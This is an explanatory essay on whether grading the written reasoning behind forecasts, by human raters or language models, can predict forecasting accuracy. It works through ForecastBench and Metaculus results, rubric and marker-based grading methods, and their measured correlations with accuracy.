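# Grading forecast rationales as a proxy for long-range forecasting skill

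## Why grade the reasoning instead of the forecast?

A forecast rationale is the written explanation that a person, or more recently an AI system, gives for a prediction. A forecaster who puts a 20% chance on a coup might add a paragraph on how often coups have happened in similar countries and what looks different this year. Grading the rationale means scoring the quality of that paragraph's reasoning, without waiting to see whether a coup happens. Researchers have mostly studied such grades on questions that resolve within weeks or months. A more ambitious use is to grade the rationales for predictions about 2050, which nobody can check for decades. If forecasters who reason well in their rationales also tend to be more accurate, readers could use the grades now to decide which forecasters to listen to.

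### How forecasters get a score

In forecasting research, forecasters assign probabilities to precise questions. A question such as "Will the governing party win the next election?" comes with a deadline and written rules for deciding the answer, and a forecaster might answer 70%. Researchers call a question resolved once its answer is known. Forecasters often start from the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. If governing parties won 14 of the last 20 comparable elections, the base rate is 70%, and the forecaster adjusts up or down for whatever is different about this election.

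The usual measure of accuracy on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. Overstating confidence makes the score worse on average. A forecaster who believes in a 70% chance and says so can expect 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while the same forecaster claiming certainty can expect 0.30.

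A single score, though, is weak evidence of skill. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening. Anna correctly says 60%, and Ben says 80%. If the event happens, Ben scores 0.04 and Anna 0.16, so the worse forecaster gets the better score 60% of the time. Anna does better only in the long run, averaging 0.24 to Ben's 0.28, and that gap is small compared with the effect of luck on a single question. Her expected lead reaches twice its standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in an average) only after about a hundred independent questions of this kind.

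Researchers therefore distinguish forecast-level accuracy, which concerns one prediction, from forecaster-level accuracy, which is a person's or system's average over many. Questions also differ in difficulty, so a person who answers only easy ones will get a good raw score. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) account for this by comparing each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. They calculate forecaster-level accuracy only for people who answered at least ten questions with a written rationale in a season, and they average over questions to reduce the noise from any single outcome.

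The practice of scoring experts' predictions goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Harford (2026) describes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* how Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts of the Cold War disagreed with one another about basic matters. Tetlock then collected checkable predictions from a growing number of experts, and his 2005 book reported that they had barely done better than chance. Later work identified a small group of people with real skill, whom Tetlock called superforecasters. The word now means someone selected for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

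That history is a reason to doubt that grading rationales will work. Tetlock turned to outcomes because the experts all explained themselves articulately, and no one could tell from their explanations which expert to believe. Harford remarks that experts and language models are both good at justifying themselves plausibly, and that outcomes help us judge their explanations. Anyone who proposes going back from outcomes to explanations has to show that something has changed since then, for instance that graders have learned to look for features of the text that are associated with accurate forecasts.

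### Where machines stand on short questions

AI forecasters have prompted much of the new interest in grading rationales. They are usually frontier models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, run inside a scaffold, which *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes as a program that guides the model through a long research process. Such a system can write any number of fluent rationales, for any question at any horizon.

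These systems are now very good at short-range questions. The main comparison with superforecasters comes from ForecastBench, a continuously updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that the outcomes are still unknown when the models answer, so they can't be in any model's training data. Half the questions in each round come from prediction platforms ("market questions"), and software generates the other half from databases of share prices, conflict events and the like ("dataset questions").

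In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading entry, from Cassi AI, generates sub-questions, searches for recent information and gathers forecasts from several models. Another model then analyses the reasoning and chooses a final number. A test comparing the accuracy of Cassi's system with that of the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear about 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Failing to find a difference is weaker than showing there is none, and the institute says the results fit parity better than a machine lead.

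Harford reports that by the autumn, the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 on the benchmark's index and the best specialised AI scored 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored over 61. A perfect forecaster would score 100 and one who always says 50% would score 50, so all of these scores are closer to those of a forecaster who always says 50% than to perfection. Someone would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and a 31.1% chance to every event that didn't.

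*Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human forecasts in the comparison come from a single exercise in July 2024. The superforecasters in that exercise worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas Good Judgment says discussion and updating are essential to how they normally forecast. The machines have meanwhile improved every few months. The institute adjusts for the two sides having answered different questions, but concedes that the adjustment grows less reliable with time. It announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

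Good Judgment also suspects some systems of copying. ForecastBench gives entrants a recent market price for each market question, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise and fall together in an exact straight line.) *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) followed up by comparing 527 entries with the market price, using more than 420,000 resolved forecasts. Of these entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did demonstrably better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came closest to doing so. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that had resolved, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 against the market's 0.100. After two years of waiting, even the best human group available had only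 a modest lead, with an uncertainty range that almost reaches zero.

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids both complaints with a comparison in which its paid professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question, on a scale where zero means equal accuracy. With 99 shared questions, the uncertainty ranged from a bot lead of 2.37 points to a human lead of 4.87. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead fell to 0.26 points in the summer, nearly a tie (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been about 20 points. Good Judgment's July reply still cited Metaculus as saying that professionals led every quarterly contest "by a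 large margin". That no longer describes the two latest seasons, although four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the summer.

Some sceptics have moved with the evidence. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year before that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, and notes that AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup in August. (He works with one of the companies involved.)

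### Why none of this scores a forecast for 2050

Every result so far comes from questions that resolve quickly. The Metaculus spring questions all concerned events between January and May 2026. Typical examples were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. A new system appears on the main ForecastBench leaderboard 50 days after it enters. Karvetski and colleagues took most of their data from a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015, in which questions stayed open for weeks or months.

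In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts predicted long-term risks to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Three years later, the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 near-term questions and found the two groups about equally accurate. The long-term forecasts, which were the point of the tournament, are still unresolved.

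Waiting for long-range forecasts to resolve would only partly solve this problem. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance of happening by 2050. The forecast will earn a Brier score of 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, but a single score is little evidence of skill. The forecaster could answer a hundred questions about 2050 instead, but their outcomes would be correlated. A major war or a long boom would affect dozens of them in the same way, so the hundred questions might provide only as much information as ten independent ones. Many of the questions people care about most concern unlikely catastrophes. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, a 1% forecast scores 0.0001 and a 5% forecast scores 0.0025. That difference would be lost in the noise of any ordinary tournament, although a government might plan quite differently for the two probabilities. For AI forecasters,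 there is also the problem that a 2026 model will be obsolete by the time anyone can score its forecasts for 2050.

Trusting whoever does best on short-range questions may be sensible, but it assumes that their skill transfers to long-range ones. Skill does not always transfer even between kinds of short-range question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, recounts tests by the Forecasting Research Institute in which the AI systems of about a year ago did significantly worse when asked how likely one event is if another happens than they did on plain questions. A good record in geopolitics also does not guarantee one in other fields. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters were among those who most underestimated recent AI progress.

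### Wanting reasons and using them as evidence

A rationale is available on the day the forecast is made, however distant the outcome, which is its whole appeal as a substitute for a score. Karvetski and colleagues stress that their grading method needs only one written rationale and no track record. There is also an older, separate argument for rationales that is easily confused with this one.

People who make decisions want reasons they can inspect. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*

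One essay, by someone whom decision-makers pay to think about the future, argues that faster, cheaper and more accurate forecasts will not by themselves be useful to them. A minister who reads "35% by 2050" can do little with the number. If the minister learns from the rationale that the 35% depends on one assumption about migration, the minister can ask the department's demographers about it and change the plan if the demographers disagree. Harford adds that doing the reasoning is valuable in itself. Scenario exercises help partly because they make experts and officials think through the future together, and anyone who has a machine write the forecast misses that.

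All of this can be true even if rationales reveal nothing about accuracy. A mediocre forecaster may write a clear, easily checked explanation full of useful leads, while a superb one may write two lines or nothing, leaving only their record as evidence of skill. Karvetski and colleagues observe that decision-makers already use explanations, often without saying so, to judge whom to trust. The minister who found the migration assumption helpful may therefore also come to believe the 35% forecast. Whether that belief is justified depends on how often good explanations accompany good forecasts, which can't be determined from how useful the explanations are to readers.

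### The five claims

The proposal to grade long-range forecasters by their rationales rests on five claims:

1. Where outcomes are known, better written reasoning goes with better accuracy.
2. Graders, whether people or language models, can see that quality in the text.
3. This holds for text that machines write.
4. It still holds once forecasters are competing for the grade.
5. It carries over from questions that resolve in months to questions that resolve in decades.

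The proposal needs all five to hold, and any one could fail even if the others hold. Good forecasters may rely on hunches they cannot put into words, or settle on a number by other means and write a tidy justification afterward; Karvetski and colleagues list both among the limits of their method. Graders may notice quality but give more weight to something else, such as length. The worry with machine-written text is that polish takes no effort. A hurried person's bad forecast often looks hurried, but a language model can supply a base rate, a counterargument and a measured tone for a number it has no good grounds for.

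Grading only people would not remove the need for the claim about machines, because a person can ask a model to draft the rationale and will have every reason to do so if money or influence depends on the grade. The same incentive could make grades that worked well in old tournaments less reliable, since those forecasters were trying to be accurate and had little to gain from pleasing a future grader.

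The step from short-range to long-range questions is the hardest to check, because checking it requires the long-range outcomes whose absence makes grading rationales attractive. The correlation between grades and long-range accuracy also can't be calculated just from how each correlates with short-range accuracy. Suppose that grades correlate at 0.5 with accuracy on short-range questions, which in turn correlates at 0.5 with accuracy on long-range ones. If grades are related to long-range accuracy only through short-range accuracy, the correlation between grades and long-range accuracy is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1, so higher grades could even go with worse long-range forecasts.

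## How is a rationale graded?

To test these claims, researchers have to turn a piece of writing into a number. The simplest way is to ask readers for an overall rating. Researchers can also score a single trait, such as whether the writer uses a base rate. Language models have also made it easy to apply a short rubric (a written list of scoring criteria) to thousands of rationales, or to score dozens of narrow features and combine the scores with a formula.

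The same short rationale can score well under one grading method and badly under another. On 20 December 2013, a forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 1 January 2014. The question would resolve "yes" only if both Koreas, the United States, China, Japan and Russia met at an official resumption of the talks. Karvetski and colleagues reprint the rationale, which begins, "Time is rapidly running to actually have the talks." The forecaster adds that the United States keeps bringing nuclear weapons into the discussion and that Kim has not yet shown any willingness to discuss them. The rationale is 33 words long, which is about the median in their data.

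### One overall rating

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored the 2011–2015 tournament from which this forecast comes. The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, the forerunner of the company Good Judgment. It trained forecasters with a checklist whose initials spell CHAMPS KNOW. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, give the ten items, which in paraphrase are:

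- C, comparison classes: find similar past cases and calculate base rates.
- H, hunt for information: share the evidence behind the prediction.
- A, adjust and update: explain why the forecast has changed.
- M, models: explain any mathematical or statistical model.
- P, post-mortem: draw lessons from past failures and successes.
- S, select: choose the right questions to answer.
- K, know the power players: describe who has influence and how they will use it.
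- N, norms and protocols: identify the laws and institutional rules that matter.
- O, other perspectives: look for blind spots, such as a new technology that could upset expectations.
- W, wildcards: consider rare events at the edge of what anyone can foresee.

In the tournament's last season, the project showed selected rationales to forecasters on a parallel platform, who rated each one from 1 ("Not at all useful") to 5 ("Extremely Useful"). A 1 meant the rationale made no use of the CHAMPS KNOW checklist, and a 5 meant great integration of it. The raters had already made forecasts on the same questions, so they knew the background, but they did not see the rationale's accompanying probability. For their analysis, Karvetski and colleagues averaged the ratings of each rationale that had at least three.

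A single overall rating leaves the rater to decide, for example, whether a good base rate makes up for ignoring the key players. Several items are also unlikely to appear in the text, because choosing the right questions happens before the forecaster writes anything, and a first rationale on a question has no earlier forecast to update. The six-party rationale covers the power players by describing what Washington and Kim want, but it has no comparison class, model or wildcard. A rater might plausibly give it a 2. Without seeing the 2% forecast, the rater could not check whether it fits the argument.

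The Forecasting Research Institute used a different rating in an experiment on teams. Participants read other people's rationales and rated from 1 to 5 how helpful each was for updating their own forecasts. This measures how much a rationale helped a particular reader, which may not match the quality of its reasoning. Readers may find a mistaken argument very helpful because it is new to them, and a sound argument doesn't help them update if they already knew it.

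Forecasting platforms also reward written reasoning, usually with looser methods. Metaculus ranks commenters by upvotes, using an index adapted from one that measures scientists' citations. A score of 10 means that a commenter has at least ten comments with at least ten upvotes each. Sometimes the organisation that wants the forecasts does the judging. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, chose five commenters to share $3,500 for their contributions to questions about its work, according to Metaculus' *Winners of the Forecast With GiveWell Series*.

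The research institute RAND recognised rationales as well as accuracy in its forecasting programme, the RAND Forecasting Initiative. RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* is an interview with two participants in one of the programme's small tournaments. Joseph Matveyenko had the top accuracy score from May through September, and Chris Adams wrote the best rationale in September. The interview does not explain who chose the winning rationale or by what criteria. Adams says that for a question about wildfires, he first worked out the trend for July, then raised his estimate because the US weather agency expected a hotter, drier month than usual. This approach would do well on the first item of CHAMPS KNOW, but it may not be why he won.

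INFER, the programme that preceded RAND's, gave similar awards. INFER's *Best of 2022* announced badges for the five forecasters with the most valuable commentaries, and INFER (2024) introduced a "Star Commenter" badge that required at least five comments. Without published criteria, nobody else can apply the same standard to new rationales and test whether those that meet it accompany more accurate forecasts.

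### Scoring a single trait

Psychologists have a longer tradition of carefully measuring single features of reasoning. One is integrative complexity, the extent to which a writer recognises different perspectives and connects them. The measure dates to the 1960s and has seven levels. Level 1 is one-dimensional, right-or-wrong reasoning. At level 3, the writer explicitly develops at least two perspectives, and at level 5 also states how they connect. At level 7, the writer explicitly describes complex interactions or trade-offs.

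Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues illustrate the scale with two rationales about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile in the summer of 2019. In the first, which scores 1.5, the writer points to recent tests, sees no sign of a slowdown and expects more. In the second, which scores 4, the writer describes a cycle of sanctions, provocation and aid, and argues that North Korea may want attention while Donald Trump is distracted. The writer adds that too much attention could cause trouble with China, and so concludes that a launch is possible but not very likely.

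A program called AutoIC scores the rationales, because coding them by hand is slow. It distinguishes two kinds of complexity. Dialectical complexity means weighing conflicting considerations, often with words such as "however". Elaborative complexity means giving several considerations that support the same conclusion, with words such as "moreover". The researchers expected only dialectical complexity to go with better forecasts. The six-party rationale gives two reasons for "no" and would probably get a low dialectical score.

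No program existed for detecting comparison classes, so the same team built one. They took 100 questions from a 2019 tournament and chose two rationales for each, one that used a comparison class and one that did not. Without this pairing, the rationales with comparison classes might all have been about commodity prices, for example, and the program might have treated words like "gold" and "crude" as signs of a comparison class. The researchers counted common words in each rationale and fitted a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. Words such as "year", "last", "average" and "below" were the most predictive. The program estimates the probability that a new rationale contains a comparison class.

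These scores had a correlation of 0.52 with human ratings of the same trait, so they are useful but far from interchangeable with those ratings. Counting words doesn't show whether a writer who mentions last year's average has used it sensibly. A trait score also covers only that trait, so a forecaster could choose a good comparison class, misread the question's deadline and still get full marks.

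### A language model with a short rubric

A language model can assess meaning as well as vocabulary, which makes it possible to automate broader judgments. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, did this for Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which AI models forecast events from the prediction market Kalshi. Every model sees the same news summaries and market prices. For the grading exercise, the researchers prompted the models to set out their reasoning explicitly. They then had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, score it from 1 to 5 on each of five dimensions:

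- whether the forecaster relies on reliable sources and ties claims to them;
- whether it extracts the important evidence;
- how clearly it combines and weights that evidence;
- how well it deals with uncertainties and counterarguments;
- whether the final probabilities follow from the analysis.

The rubric describes every level of every dimension. For combining evidence, a 5 requires "explicit numerical weights" and a justification for each, a 3 requires some basic logic with implied weights, and a 1 means the rationale only lists facts. On the last dimension, a 5 means a reader could derive every probability mathematically from the evidence and weights. The grader is also given an example that a human expert has assessed, and it must justify its scores. Yang and colleagues ask it to be strict and give "no participation trophies" for effort.

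The six-party rationale would score poorly on this rubric, which gives credit only for reasoning that a reader can see and check. It might get, for example, 1 for sources, 2 for evidence, 2 for combination, 1 for uncertainties and 2 for the link to the probability, for an average of 1.6. Yet if the talks don't resume, the 2% forecast gets an excellent Brier score of 0.0004.

Some of its criteria are also debatable. The instructions rank official data above reputable news, and news above market prices. But in the team's experiments, models that saw only market prices forecast almost as well on average as models that also saw news. Citing the Federal Reserve instead of a betting price may therefore be good scholarly practice without improving the forecast.

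### Sixty markers and one score

Karvetski and colleagues used sixty narrow criteria, which they call Explanation Quality Markers (EQMs), instead of a few broad ones. They drew the markers from forecasting practice, earlier studies of rationales and the wider psychology of judgment. They recorded in advance whether they expected each marker to be associated with higher accuracy, lower accuracy or neither, and later grouped the markers into six families.

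| Family | Markers | An example, and what it looks for | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and emotion | 11 | Simplification Bias: reduces a complex situation to a simplistic view | Lower |
| Analytical reasoning | 13 | Statistical Reasoning: uses past events or data, for instance to get a base rate | Higher |
| Alignment and discipline | 10 | Timing: considers how long the question has left and uses this in the forecast | Higher |
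| Evidential sourcing | 8 | Source at Face Value: uses a source without questioning it | Higher |
| Integrative reasoning and cognitive framing | 13 | Dialectical Reasoning: acknowledges factors that point in different directions | Higher |
| Attitude and uncertainty management | 5 | Inevitable or Impossible: presents the outcome as certain either way | Neither |

The researchers reasoned that Source at Face Value, though it may look like a fault, is better than simply asserting a view because it uses some outside information.

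The final sample contains 55,463 of the 424,764 rationales from the tournament. It includes only the first rationale each forecaster wrote on each yes-or-no question, and excludes any under ten words. Many of the discarded rationales explained nothing, including the stock phrase "Affirming prior forecast", which appears more than 37,000 times.

A language model then grades each rationale in a single request. The prompt contains the question, the possible answers, the formal resolution criteria, the date, the forecaster's probability, the rationale, and the names and definitions of all sixty markers. For each marker, the model returns 0 for no evidence, 1 for partial or mixed evidence, and 2 for clear evidence. The prompt includes no graded examples or keyword lists. Grading all the rationales with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers used for most of their results, cost about $400, or 0.7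 cents per rationale. They estimate 1.8 cents per rationale with the newer Claude Opus 4.7.

The model receives the probability, which the human raters in the tournament did not see. It needs the number to score markers such as Forecast and Rationale Align, which measures whether the text and the probability point to the same outcome with the same degree of confidence. An EQM score therefore depends on the probability as well as the writing. The number could also affect how the model interprets the rest of the text, for example by making a vague argument seem more decisive.

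The scores also depend on grading all the markers together. When the researchers had GPT-4o grade 500 rationales on one marker at a time, it gave 497 of them the maximum score for Forecast and Rationale Misalign, which is supposed to identify a mismatch between text and number. This implausible result disappeared when the model had the full list, perhaps because it could compare the marker with its opposite. Deleting markers to shorten the list could therefore change the remaining scores. The choice of model also affects the scores. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on whether a marker was present 82% of the time.

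The next step turns the separate scores into one composite score. Ten markers drop out because they appear in fewer than 1% of rationales. Among them is Fermi Breakdown, the practice of splitting a question into parts and estimating each one, which Matveyenko recommends in his RAND interview. The composite gives no credit for it. The other fifty enter a formula:

composite = b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + b₅₀z₅₀

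Each z is a marker score minus the marker's average, divided by its standard deviation, so it measures how unusual the score is. The researchers choose the weights, b, to predict how much better a forecast did than the median of up to 11 forecasts that other people had just made on the same question. If that median was 5%, the six-party forecaster said 2%, and no talks took place, the forecaster's lead is 0.0025 − 0.0004 = 0.0021 Brier points.

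Ordinary regression would give all fifty markers some weight, including those that happened to go with accuracy by luck. The researchers instead use a method called LASSO, which picks the weights that minimise

average squared prediction error + λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |b₅₀|)

The second term is a penalty on large weights. A marker gets a nonzero weight only if it improves the predictions enough to offset the penalty, and the rest get exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer markers. The researchers try different values of λ and choose the one that gives the best predictions on held-out data. They also divide the 368 questions into five groups and grade the rationales in each group with weights fitted to the other four, so a question's outcome never influences the grades of its own rationales.

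They also fit a second set of weights to each forecaster's average accuracy, using that person's marker scores averaged over a season. The table below gives both sets of weights for six markers. The scores for the six-party rationale are illustrative, not the ones GPT-4o gave.

| Marker | Illustrative score | Reason | Weight for a single forecast | Weight for a forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast and Rationale Align | 2 | The text points to "no" and 2% is low | +0.023 | +0.046 |
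| Timing | 2 | Its first argument is the lack of time | +0.001 | +0.032 |
| Causal Reasoning | 1 | It names an obstacle but gives little detail | −0.003 | −0.010 |
| Statistical Reasoning | 0 | It has no data or past cases | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Inside View | 2 | It considers only the current situation | 0 | −0.027 |
| Extreme Confidence | 0 | It never says that talks "will not" happen | −0.019 | 0 |

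The weights in the composite apply to standardised scores, not raw scores. Suppose the average score for Forecast and Rationale Align is 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.5 (both numbers are invented). A score of 2 is then only 0.4 standard deviations above average and adds 0.4 × 0.023 = 0.009 to the composite. A score of 0 is 3.6 standard deviations below average and subtracts 0.083. Nearly every rationale shows some alignment, so lacking it lowers the composite much more than having it raises it.

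The six-party rationale looks respectable on these six markers when judged as a single forecast. It matches its number and doesn't overclaim, and its lack of a base rate hardly matters. The same habits would look worse averaged over a forecaster's season, where ignoring past cases carries a substantial penalty.

### Where the weights come from

Every method that considers more than one feature has to decide how much each should count. Yang and colleagues take a plain average of their five dimensions, so that good sourcing counts for exactly as much as a sensible final probability. In the CHAMPS KNOW ratings, the weights are in each rater's head and may differ from one rater to the next. Either way, they reflect what people believe about good forecasting. The EQM weights instead come from outcomes. (The comparison-class program is also a fitted model, but the researchers fitted it to their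 own labels, so it learned to recognise the trait and not to predict accuracy.)

Fitting weights to outcomes can correct mistaken beliefs. Karvetski and colleagues expected lower accuracy from forecasters who complain that a situation is too complex to predict, a marker called Wallowing in Uncertainty. But the marker's weight for forecasters was positive (+0.011), so a rubric based on the researchers' expectations would have penalized it. Most of the other weights had the expected sign.

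Individual weights are easy to misread, though. Fact Based, a marker for rationales that consist mostly of verifiable statements, is associated with higher accuracy on its own but has a weight of zero in both formulas. Other markers carry much of the same information, and LASSO tends to drop redundant ones. More strangely, Inevitable or Impossible raises the single-forecast composite while Extreme Confidence lowers it, and their definitions overlap so much that a forecaster would struggle to use them as advice. A rubric written by experts may predict accuracy less well, but it usually gives a writer a clearer idea of what to improve.

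Experts still influence the fitted score, because LASSO can only choose among the markers they thought to include. The score also depends on the setting. Teaming Agree, which looks for agreement with a teammate's point, has one of the largest positive weights for forecasters (+0.025) in a tournament with teams, but it doesn't apply to someone who works alone. Some markers also need new definitions for other kinds of forecast. Karvetski and colleagues rewrote five EQMs to apply them to numerical estimates instead of probabilities. Their new version of Alignment, for instance, checks whether the forecaster's range is as wide as the uncertainty in the text.

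Graders can apply an expert rubric today to the rationale for a forecast about 2050. Fitting weights requires known outcomes, so the weights for such a forecast have to come from questions that have already resolved. The weights from this tournament would give a forecaster substantial credit for Timing, which the six-party rationale earned for the observation that less than two weeks remained.

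## Do people who reason better on paper forecast better?

People who reason better on paper do forecast better on questions that have resolved. The link is weak for a single forecast and much stronger for a forecaster's average over a season. Early researchers looked for it by counting words, and language models have since let researchers examine the reasoning more closely.

### What counting words could find

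In Tetlock's research on experts, those who wrote more balanced explanations, with phrases such as "on the other hand", were less overconfident. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a review of ways to identify good forecasters, puts that correlation at about 0.37. But overconfidence is only one part of accuracy, and a forecaster can become less overconfident without getting better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

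*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) tested whether the way people justify their forecasts is linked to their accuracy. It used about 55,000 forecasts with written justifications by 2,284 people on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and compared the 500 most accurate people with the 500 least accurate. The better forecasters wrote more (69 words on average against 47), used more numbers and quoted outside sources more often. They also wrote more about the past, less about the present and future, and hedged more. A model given only a person's writing identified the person's group about 70% of the time. With 1,000 people in each group, which brings in forecasters near the middle, it was right about 65% of the time.

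The researchers then ran a test closer to what a reader of long-range forecasts would need. They gave their models only the first rationale each new forecaster had written, and used them to predict which forecasters would end up in the more accurate half. Of the 100 people each model ranked highest, between 64 and 67 did. Of the 100 ranked highest by the Brier score of that same first forecast, which can't be calculated until the outcome is known, 62 did. The difference is well within chance, so one rationale was about as informative as one outcome, which is only weak evidence of skill.

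In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) used the programs described above to measure two habits of thought, the use of comparison classes and dialectical complexity. Among 485 paid online workers who made forecasts in 2019, the correlation with accuracy was 0.18 for comparison classes and 0.20 for dialectical complexity. In the 2011–2015 tournament, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.28. Longer rationales tend to score higher on both traits, and length had a correlation of 0.12 with accuracy in the 2019 data, but the two traits predicted accuracy significantly better than length did.

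In the tournament's last season, forecasters could also tick a box to report that they had used a comparison class. These reports correlated only 0.15 with accuracy, while the program's scores of the same people's written rationales correlated 0.33.

Simple word categories predicted accuracy less consistently across datasets. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues found that tentative words such as "perhaps" correlated with accuracy among the online workers (r = 0.17) but hardly at all in the tournament (r = 0.03). Zong and colleagues found the opposite relationship in a second dataset, in which 19 financial analysts predicted company earnings. Each analyst's more accurate forecasts contained fewer uncertain statements than their less accurate ones. One explanation is that good forecasters hedge more than bad ones, but anyone is more likely to be right when they feel sure. If so, a grader who rewards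 hedging would favour better forecasters, but would also favour each forecaster's less accurate forecasts.

### Sixty markers and 55,463 forecasts

In the largest test, the EQM study, GPT-4o scored rationales from the 2011–2015 tournament on sixty markers, and a formula combined the scores. Karvetski and colleagues preregistered the study's two main hypotheses, which were that the combined score would predict the accuracy of single forecasts better than older text analysis, and that it would also better predict the accuracy of forecasters.

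For a single forecast, they measured accuracy as the lead over the crowd of up to 11 recent forecasters:

lead = Brier score of the crowd's median − Brier score of the forecast

The average forecast in the sample did 0.04 worse than the crowd. Some 43% of forecasts beat it, 9% tied and 48% did worse.

For a forecaster, they first calculated a score on each question:

question score = (average forecaster's Brier score − this forecaster's Brier score) / standard deviation

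Each person's accuracy score was the average of their standardized Brier scores over all the questions they answered in a season. If the average Brier score on a question is 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.10, someone who scores 0.15 gets +0.5. Each Brier score is itself an average over every day the question was open, so a forecaster who keeps their forecast up to date does better. But the grade is based only on the first rationale on each question.

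The composite correlated 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters. For the older methods, which combined 122 measures such as complexity scores and word-category counts, the correlations were 0.06 and 0.39. The forecaster correlations are based on 1,770 cases, where each case is one person in one season with at least ten usable rationales.

Correlations are hard to picture, but a standard formula turns them into odds. Pick two forecasters at random, and suppose that grades and accuracy follow a joint normal distribution (the two-dimensional version of the bell curve) with correlation r. The chance that the one with the better grade is also the more accurate is

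P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This formula gives 50% at r = 0 and 100% at r = 1. At r = 0.51 it gives 0.5 + 0.535/3.142, or about 67%, so the better-graded of two forecasters is more accurate about two times in three. For two single forecasts, r = 0.19 gives about 56%. The older text analysis gives 63% for forecasters and 52% for single forecasts.

These odds are approximate, especially for single forecasts, whose leads over the crowd are unevenly distributed and include many ties. They also describe an average pair, so the odds are close to even when two grades are nearly equal and better than 67% when they are far apart.

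The results did not depend much on the details of the analysis. Scoring everything again with Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 0.15 for forecasts and 0.54 for forecasters. A more flexible formula, which allowed markers to interact, raised the figure for forecasts only to 0.22. Of the 36 markers with a clearly significant link to forecasters' accuracy, 34 pointed in the direction the researchers had predicted.

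### Why averaging makes the link look stronger

Luck explains much of the gap between 0.19 and 0.51. A sound forecast sometimes gets a bad Brier score, and no grader can predict that from the text. Averaging scores over many questions removes some of this luck.

The effect is easy to calculate. Let R be the share of the variation in single scores that comes from lasting differences between forecasters. For an average over n independent questions, that share grows to

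R(n) = nR / (1 + (n − 1)R)

and a grade that has a correlation of ρ with true skill will have a correlation of ρ√R(n) with measured accuracy. Take some invented values, R = 0.05 and ρ = 0.6. The measured correlation is then 0.13 with one question, 0.35 with ten and 0.49 with forty, although the grade is equally good at detecting skill in every case. Averaging a person's grades over many rationales removes noise from the grades too.

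Removing luck explains only part of the difference between 0.19 and 0.51. The two figures also use different weights and different measures of accuracy. In addition, the season's score rewards updating, which has little to do with the first rationale, except that conscientious people may be good at both.

The two-in-three odds apply to forecasters with at least ten graded rationales each. Someone comparing two forecasts for 2050 from one paragraph each should start from a figure closer to 56%. Asking each forecaster for rationales on many questions would improve those odds.

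### What the grade picks up

Each formula gives nonzero weight to about twenty of the fifty usable markers. Agreement between text and number raises both composites most. In the composite for single forecasts, the largest penalty is for Extreme Confidence, followed by Confirmation Bias (−0.010), which means favouring one outcome and presenting only evidence for it. In the composite for forecasters, the largest penalties are for Simplification Bias (−0.036) and a mismatch between text and number (−0.031). Attention to timing earns the second-largest credit in that composite.

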